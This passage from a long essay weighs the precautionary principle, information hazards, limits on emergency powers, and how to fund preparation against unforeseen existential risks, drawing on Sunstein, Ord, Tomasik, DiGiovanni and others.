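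The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning a new drug protects patients from its side effects but may leave others to die of the disease. Closing nuclear power stations removes one risk but may lead to more pollution from coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

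This objection applies directly to unknown dangers, because a new technology might cause a disaster that nobody has imagined, but it might also prevent one. Sunstein still accepted precautions against possible catastrophes when the odds are unknown, as long as people also count the costs and risks of those precautions.

In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and two colleagues reviewed 88 cases that critics or experts had described as regulatory false alarms. They judged that only four really were false alarms. These were the American responses to a maize disease and to swine flu in the 1970s, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, and fears that irradiated food would harm consumers. In many of the other cases, the risk was real, the science was unsettled, or regulators had not acted.

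The result shows that critics had chosen their examples badly, but it doesn't give the share of all precautions that were mistaken. Suppose regulators had acted on 1,000 weak warnings, 200 of which were false. If critics had complained about 88 cases, most of them poor examples, a review of those cases would still have found only a few false alarms. The four false alarms found in the actual review did not include the largely mistaken fear of recombinant DNA.

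Case studies of ignored warnings have the opposite problem. Most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* involve early warnings that people failed to act on, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in one of its chapters, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Such cases help explain how warnings go unheeded, but they can't show how many equally worrying warnings came to nothing.

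Some false alarms are also hard to detect. A ban can prevent the research that would have shown it was unnecessary, and nobody can name the patients an abandoned drug would have saved. A fair test of warnings would start with every warning from a particular period, before anyone knew the outcomes, and track what happened.

### When a warning spreads the danger

Looking for dangers can do harm even if no government acts on the results. An *information hazard* is a risk that comes from spreading true information. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the idea for the bomb.

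Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to help a person work out how to do it. Nielsen recounts how the American bomb designer Ted Taylor told a journalist that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear weapon, but would not describe it fully. After reading the interview, another physicist worked out the design. Nielsen suspects that something similar happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired some people to found the companies that now lead the field.

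Secrets are also hard to keep when many people find them independently. If 20 researchers discover the same dangerous idea and each has a 5% chance of deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Those who publish may believe that it will help.

Defensive work can spread information and skills that attackers need. Nielsen quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt criticising a project that looks for animal viruses capable of starting pandemics, publishes their genomes and ranks them by threat. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on defences against anthrax and had helped with the investigation, but he died before any trial.

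Not every warning carries this risk. Attackers learned of no new weapon from the prediction of nuclear winter, but they did learn that a large attack could ruin their own harvests. The warning about mirror bacteria is a harder case because it drew attention to an organism that a would-be attacker might never have considered. But it probably came well before anyone could build one, and scientists could not have agreed to avoid the work without knowing about the danger. Publication seems easiest to justify when many people need the information for defence and few could use it to attack.

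### Limits on preparation

A law can define when emergency powers begin even if nobody can name the cause. For example, it might let officials close airports for two weeks if unexplained deaths passed a set number in several cities. Outsiders could then check whether the powers were justified and when they should end. But such a law would not help against a weapon that did most of its damage before anyone had counted the deaths.

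Expiry dates make governments argue for their powers again, but legislators may simply renew them, as happened with the Patriot Act. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. A state of emergency lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60%. A government facing a real and lasting danger could probably still win that vote, but a government with a large enough majority could also win it without a good reason.

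Outside reviewers can question the assumptions that Cremer and Kemp worry about, provided the government doesn't choose all the reviewers. But outside review conflicts with the need to keep some information secret. A large citizens' panel can't safely study the design of a new weapon, while a few experts with security clearance may overlook the same things as the people they are checking. One compromise is to let the panel see the powers, their costs and how often officials use them, while a smaller group examines the technical evidence.

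Governments can also favour measures that are easy to reverse, and ask what a hostile successor could do with each one. A tyrant would gain little from a store of grain or a laboratory that tests sewage for germs, but a great deal from cameras that watch every citizen. Publication is the hardest step to reverse, so researchers who find a possible danger could first tell only the few people able to check it or build a defence.

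These limits do not remove Sunstein's difficulty, because people still have to compare risks they cannot see. They also do not answer Bostrom's argument about timing. If anyone could suddenly make a bomb from glass and a battery, a country that had refused to build a surveillance system would have no time to build one. But a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe, and a surveillance system built to stop such bombs could make that tyranny more likely.

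## How much effort should go to unnamed dangers?

A government has a limited budget, even if it keeps to harmless measures such as grain stores. Money it spends on unnamed dangers can't go to vaccines or AI safety, where people at least know what they are trying to prevent. Writers who favour broad preparation often argue from history, because it is easier to see what an earlier generation should have done.

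### Advice for someone in 1500

Beckstead gives the example of someone in 1500 who wanted future people to be able to talk over long distances. That person would have done better to become a teacher than to draw telephones. Beckstead says this advice applies only if future people will want the same thing and be far better at achieving it, and if there is no very effective way to work on it directly now. Unnamed dangers mostly meet these conditions. Later generations will want to survive, they will probably know more about what threatens them, and nobody can work directly on a danger they can't describe. But if a danger strikes before anyone understands it, there will be no better-informed successors to deal with it.

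In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) imagines someone in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. They would have known almost nothing of modern economics, biology or computing, and would almost certainly have picked the wrong problem to work on. But they might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people cooperate would still be useful centuries later. Tomasik compares direct work on distant problems to Socrates trying to find out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates had no hope of answering that question, but he could encourage people to think about such questions.

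In *Optimal existential risk reduction investment*, Branwen (2014) argues for economic growth instead. In a passage reproduced on the EA Forum, an Englishman in 1500 decides that saving humanity is the most important task and spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. His research would have been worthless, but through ordinary work, investment or science he could have contributed a little to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and rockets. Branwen tentatively suggests that societies should spend more on protection as they get richer.

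Tomasik and Branwen agree that broad work was best but disagree about which work that was. Tomasik deliberately leaves technology and economic growth off the list of safe bets, because faster technology might do more harm than good. The same growth led to both vaccines and nuclear weapons. Both writers also have the benefit of hindsight. A thoughtful person in 1500 might have concluded that a stronger Church was the best general protection for humanity, and few people would have disagreed.

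### Who already pays for broad work

Ord objects to such historical comparisons because people can now work directly on today's main risks. He also points out, according to the EA Forum, that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reports his estimate that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks.

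The difference in funding matters because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth. Suppose each doubling of a budget does as much good as the previous doubling, and broad work has 10,000 times as much money as targeted work. An extra million dollars would then be a 10,000 times smaller percentage increase for broad work than for targeted work. For that million to do equal good in either area, doubling the broad budget would have to do 10,000 times as much good as doubling the targeted budget.

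This depends on what counts as broad. A ratio of tens of thousands presumably comes from including ordinary spending on things like schools and science, very little of which has anything to do with catastrophes. Research on food that grows without sunlight is also broad, because it helps against many dangers, but its budget is tiny. The same is true of drills for emergencies that fit no existing plan. Ord's point about money is a strong argument against funding one more school to guard against unknown dangers, but hardly an argument against these neglected kinds of broad work.

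### A break-even calculation

Ord's 2020 estimates are personal judgements, but they allow a rough comparison between measures. If we treat AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers as mutually exclusive causes of existential catastrophe, his figures for them add up to 1 in 6 over the century.

A measure that halved the unforeseen risk of 1 in 30 would remove 1 in 60. Other measures would have to make these cuts to remove the same amount:

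| What the measure acts on | Risk over the century | Cut needed to remove 1 in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen dangers only | 1 in 30 | 50% |
| Engineered pandemics only | 1 in 30 | 50% |
| AI only | 1 in 10 | 17% |
| All three equally | 1 in 6 | 10% |

A broad measure can therefore be much weaker against each danger and still do as much good. But few measures work equally well against every danger. Stored food, for example, would do little against an AI that had taken control of the world. A measure that does nothing about AI would have to cut the other two risks by 25% to do as much good.

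Suppose Ord's figure is too high and the unforeseen risk is really 0.1%, as Pamlin and Armstrong thought. A measure that works only on unforeseen dangers would then lose 97% of its value. A measure that cuts all three risks by 10% would lose only about a fifth, because most of its benefit comes from reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. A planner who doesn't know how large the unforeseen risk is should therefore prefer measures that also help against named dangers.

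Nobody has shown that any broad measure achieves a 10% cut. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* favours reforms that would make governments care more about the distant future, but concedes that the value of broad improvements to political institutions is very hard to establish.

When nobody knows which risks are easiest to reduce, Ord suggests dividing resources in proportion to each risk's share of the total risk. By his figures, unforeseen dangers would get about a fifth. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote after spending seven weeks on one chapter of the book, objects that Ord doesn't justify this rule. The four also doubt that all risks are equally hard to reduce. Scientists understand engineered pandemics fairly well, and most of the remaining problems concern engineering and regulation, but researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe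 would unfold.

They would rather build up resilience to an acceptable level first, then put the remaining effort into specific risks, changing course as warning signs appear. They compare Ord's method to that of the banks before 2008, which trusted their calculations of risk and had no protection when those proved wrong. But they don't say what level of resilience is acceptable, and they admit that, in taking this approach, they accept the loss of part of the population. The approach also offers little protection against AI, the largest risk on Ord's list, if a hostile system would hunt down the survivors.

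### Why unforeseen risk makes known risks matter less

The size of the unforeseen risk also affects how much people gain over many centuries by removing a known one. If humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, every century, it can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries, just as someone who rolls a die once a day waits six days, on average, for a six.

Now suppose there is a known risk of 3% per century, on top of an unforeseen risk of either 3% or 15%:

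| Unforeseen risk per century | Expected survival, in centuries | After removing the known risk | After halving the unforeseen risk instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17 | 33 | 22 |
| 15% | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Removing the known risk doubles humanity's expected future if the unforeseen risk is low. If the unforeseen risk is high, removing the known risk adds only about one century, because something else will probably cause extinction soon. In that case, halving the unforeseen risk would do more good than removing the known one.

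The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument in "Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils". Its main result, according to rileyharris in *rileyharris's Shortform*, is that reducing existential risk is most plausibly not overwhelmingly valuable. In a simple version of the argument, every century carries the same existential risk *r*, and people can remove it only for their own century. Humanity can expect to complete 1/*r* more centuries if they remove it and (1 − *r*)/*r* if they don't. The difference is exactly one century, whether *r* is 1% or 20%, because a higher risk gives people more to prevent now but also shortens the future they would be saving.

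The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he believes this is the most dangerous period humanity will ever encounter. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk would add about 167 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the later risk were 15% per century, it would add only 1.1.

Risk might rise at first and then decline, because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of the revised version of Thorstad's paper, reports that he considers this the best argument for a temporary period of danger but still finds it weak. The economic model behind it assumes that risk comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks seem to come from new technology. It also assumes that societies will respond sensibly and that their efforts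 will be enough. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* examines a model of this kind and finds that other, equally reasonable assumptions can easily overturn its conclusions. The more modest claim that survives is that as people become better off, they care more about preserving their future compared with consuming more today.

Broad and targeted work depend on each other. Removing a known danger is worth most if later generations face little unforeseen risk, which is unlikely without some general ability to notice and handle surprises. Even small risks add up. Founders Pledge calculates that a 0.1% chance of extinction each year would give humanity less than a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

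People who care mainly about those alive today can ignore most of this. For them, removing a 3% risk is worth about the same whatever happens in later centuries.

### Allowing for a surprise without describing it

These calculations treat unforeseen risk as a number like any other. Decision theorists usually recommend choosing the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This method requires a list of outcomes, which people can't complete if they haven't thought of some of them.

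Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus in Australia. She can release a moth that might eat the cactus, or keep paying people to dig it up. She thinks the choice depends only on whether the moth will eat the cactus. It hasn't occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants instead, or that a chemical might work better than either option. When Australia actually released the moth in the 1920s, it destroyed the cactus without causing other harm, but some other Australian attempts to control one species with another went badly.

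Nobody can predict exactly what they will become aware of, because they would have to be aware of it already. But people can learn which situations tend to produce surprises. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a decision-maker can anticipate becoming more aware without departing far from standard decision theory.

For example, the conservationist could use past experience to allow for surprises. Suppose that, compared with digging, success is worth 10 and failure costs 1, and that she thinks the moth has a 70% chance of success. The expected value of releasing it is:

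(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 1) = 6.7

Now suppose that one in five earlier releases of foreign species had an effect nobody expected, at an average cost of 40. The expected value becomes:

(0.8 × 6.7) − (0.2 × 40) = −2.64

She should keep digging, even though she can't say what would go wrong.

This works because she has earlier releases to count. Steele and Stefánsson also discuss solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Nobody has tried it on a global scale, so there is no comparable record, and there can't be one for dangers that could end humanity.

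Surprises can also be good. Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904 without considering climate change, but avoiding emissions later turned out to be one of the best reasons for choosing water over coal.

### Can anyone compare the options?

Surprises can be good or bad, but they don't necessarily cancel out. In 2005, Tomasik assumed that they did while discussing seat belts with a friend, and he later wrote an imaginary conversation to show why this was wrong. Seat belts save lives, but the people they save go on to eat chickens and fish, which is bad for animals. Safer cars also encourage more driving and therefore more car parks, which might spare many wild animals short and painful lives. But more driving also means more greenhouse gases, which could make politics less stable. The verdict on seat belts changes with each new effect, so it depends on how many effects someone considers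 before stopping.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, develops this worry into a general argument. It concerns impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. In *Cluelessness* (2026), he sets out the argument in three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need a reason to expect that it would come out ahead if they could add up every consequence.
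- If their understanding of the consequences is vague enough, they have no such reason.
- Everyone's understanding of consequences across the whole of space and time is that vague.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

DiGiovanni represents this vagueness by using many sets of probabilities instead of one. One action counts as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every set. Suppose a large food stockpile would save lives after a disaster but might also make a reckless leader more willing to risk a war. If its expected value is +5 under one reasonable set of probabilities and −3 under another, building it is neither better nor worse than not building it. The two options aren't equally good either. If they were, an extra benefit of 1 would make building the stockpile better, but the values would become +6 and −2, and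 one is still negative. DiGiovanni calls such options incomparable.

He expects this with almost every important choice, partly because the effects people have thought of aren't a fair sample of those they haven't. People notice possibilities that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that make their favourite projects look good. When they discover a new drawback, they should probably expect to find more, but nobody knows how many.

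The argument also applies to targeted work. DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, or work to prevent harm from AI systems that may not share their makers' aims. In his illustration, this work could lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by two percentage points, or raise it by one if it makes companies complacent. He invented these numbers to show that nobody has good grounds for choosing more precise ones. So anyone who uses the argument against broad preparation must also give up the impartial case for AI safety and pandemic defences.

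DiGiovanni doesn't think we can escape the problem by building capacity, which means giving money, knowledge and good institutions to later generations, who may know more, and leaving the hard choices to them. Movements and campaigns can backfire. Early warnings about AI, for example, seem to have inspired some people to build it. Saving money or doing research has less obvious side effects, but other donors might copy someone who saves and neglect an urgent problem. Successors with more resources will do what seems best to them, but that doesn't show that empowering them is a good choice given what we know now.

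DiGiovanni doesn't think Tomasik's example of an altruist in 1800 settles the matter. Peace and reflection helped people on Earth for two centuries, but he sees this as weak evidence about what would benefit all beings over millions of years, when the most important causes may be completely different.

### Replies to DiGiovanni

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that no plausible degree of vagueness in our probabilities would undermine the case for helping the distant future. They thought that on any reasonable probabilities, work on AI risk would save more than 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how often such work could do harm. In 2025 Greaves and MacAskill argued that unawareness is no more fundamental a problem than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases people lack information and still have to weigh the possibilities.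 DiGiovanni replies that people who are merely uncertain can say what the possibilities are.

Ngo, another critic, points out that everyday decisions have the same defects. Someone who changes jobs can't list every consequence or model any of them precisely, yet presumably they aren't clueless about what to do. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree, but thinks people cross a clear threshold into cluelessness when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He believes that decisions about the good of the whole universe cross this threshold and that ordinary decisions usually don't. Chappell, Mogensen and others find some actions so obviously better than others that they would sooner reject one of his premises. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can simply see which action has the best consequences over all of space and time.

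A newer objection is that people become aware of things by acting. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tests this with simulations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results and endorsed the argument. Each simulated agent could try any of ten projects, about half of them harmful, or do nothing. An agent that acted only when a project looked good under all its probabilities never acted in any of 300 runs, so it learned nothing. An agent with the same beliefs that chose at random among incomparable options did about as well as one that used precise probabilities, because it learned from its results. But when the agents got no feedback, a precise best guess did no better than a coin toss.

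The essay also compares staying in a familiar field with exploring a new one. The familiar field yields a reward of 1 per step. The new field yields 2 per step if it turns out well, but otherwise the explorer loses 50 once and then returns to the familiar field. Over ten steps, exploring is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 84%. Over 500 steps, a chance above 9% is enough. An agent that knows only that the chance is between 15% and 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 steps ahead of it.

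DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he had never recommended inaction and had only denied that altruists have an impartial reason to prefer anything else to it. He also pointed out that people may learn many new considerations without learning all the ones that matter, and that nobody knows how many steps humanity has left.

The model is also limited as a guide to existential risk because it assumes that the explorer survives a bad result and loses only 50. If a bad result ended everything, exploring would beat staying only if the chance of success were above 50%, however many steps remained. The argument therefore supports learning through small, survivable steps, such as research, emergency drills and horizon scanning, much more than it supports trying out a technology that might be fatal.

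DiGiovanni's argument seems much stronger about the next million years than about the next 50. Food stores could have bad effects nobody has thought of, but there is plenty of evidence that people with food survive failed harvests better than people without it.

### What people alive today would pay

If DiGiovanni is right, people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, and governments still have their ordinary duties to the people they serve. A health minister, for example, can fulfill those duties without knowing how a vaccine will affect anything beyond Earth.

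Duties to people alive today could justify a great deal of spending. *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk* finds that, in most of the scenarios it considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI would be worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

Similar reasoning suggests roughly what protection against unforeseen dangers might be worth. Suppose Ord's 1 in 30 is spread evenly over the century and every such catastrophe kills everyone. Each person then has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of dying this way each year. American agencies value preventing one death at $10 million or somewhat more. At $10 million, removing the whole risk would be worth about $3,300 a year to each American. Removing a tenth of it would be worth about $330 each, or more than $110 billion a year for the country. With Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of 0.1%, the national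 figure falls to about $3.4 billion.

Even the lower figure would pay for a lot of food research and emergency drills. But both figures are for a result that nobody knows how to guarantee. If a programme removed only a thousandth of the risk, the justified spending would range from about $34 million to $1.1 billion a year. The calculation also leaves out the benefits against named dangers, which are probably larger for most broad measures.

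### Saving money for later

A government or donor that doesn't know what to buy can keep the money until people identify a specific danger. The main advantage is that the money could then go to targeted work, because people would know which laboratory to fund or which chemical to ban. Invested money can also grow. At 5% a year above inflation, a dollar becomes about $11.50 in 50 years. The economist Phil Trammell sets out the case for saving in an interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*.

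*Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction*, which summarizes a master's thesis, models a donor who wants humanity to last as long as possible. In the model, a donor with little money should let the fund grow to a certain size before spending any of it. The title describes the model as "too simplistic". The donor lives forever and earns interest without risk, so the fund can't fail.

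A real fund can be lost to war, theft, bad management or a government that takes the money. If the chance of that is 2% a year, a fund earning 5% has an expected value after 50 years of about $4.20 for every dollar saved, instead of $11.50. If the fund earns only 2%, its expected value is slightly less than the original dollar. The risk of extinction matters much less to the saver. At Ord's rate of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first 50 years is about 9%.

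Early spending may also have lasting effects. If a donor funds a treaty now that makes war less likely for the next century, the treaty protects people during the years when the money would otherwise have been growing. *Giving now vs later for existential risk* compares spending now with spending in 100 years. It departs from the standard economic model by assuming that donors can change the chance of extinction, instead of taking that chance as given.

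Some institutions last for centuries. Founders Pledge mentions Iceland's parliament, founded in 930, Al-Azhar University in Cairo, founded in 970, and Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that stayed in business for more than 1,400 years. But this list of survivors doesn't show how many other institutions disappeared. A fund can also last without serving its purpose, if later trustees care about something else or become so attached to the money that they never judge an emergency serious enough to spend it on. The law may limit saving too. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so one that earns 5% won't grow.

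The fund could lose much of its value in a disaster, just when its managers need it. Share prices often fall in a crisis, and money buys little if factories have closed or every country wants the same equipment. The managers could keep part of the fund in cash or sign advance contracts for supplies such as protective masks, but either would slow the fund's growth.

AI makes the timing harder to judge. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a century of progress could soon happen in a decade, a fund may have only a few years to grow before its managers need to spend it. At 5% a year, it would grow by only about 28% in five years. But the same money might buy far more research once AI systems can do most of it cheaply. That would favour saving some money to buy computing power later, provided the managers can get it when demand is high.

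Even a well-run fund can't buy experience at short notice. Vaccine teams take years to build and are hard to restart, and officials who have never practised working together won't do it well just because they receive money. A fund could spend part of its income each year on keeping such people employed and trained, and save the rest until its managers can identify a specific danger.
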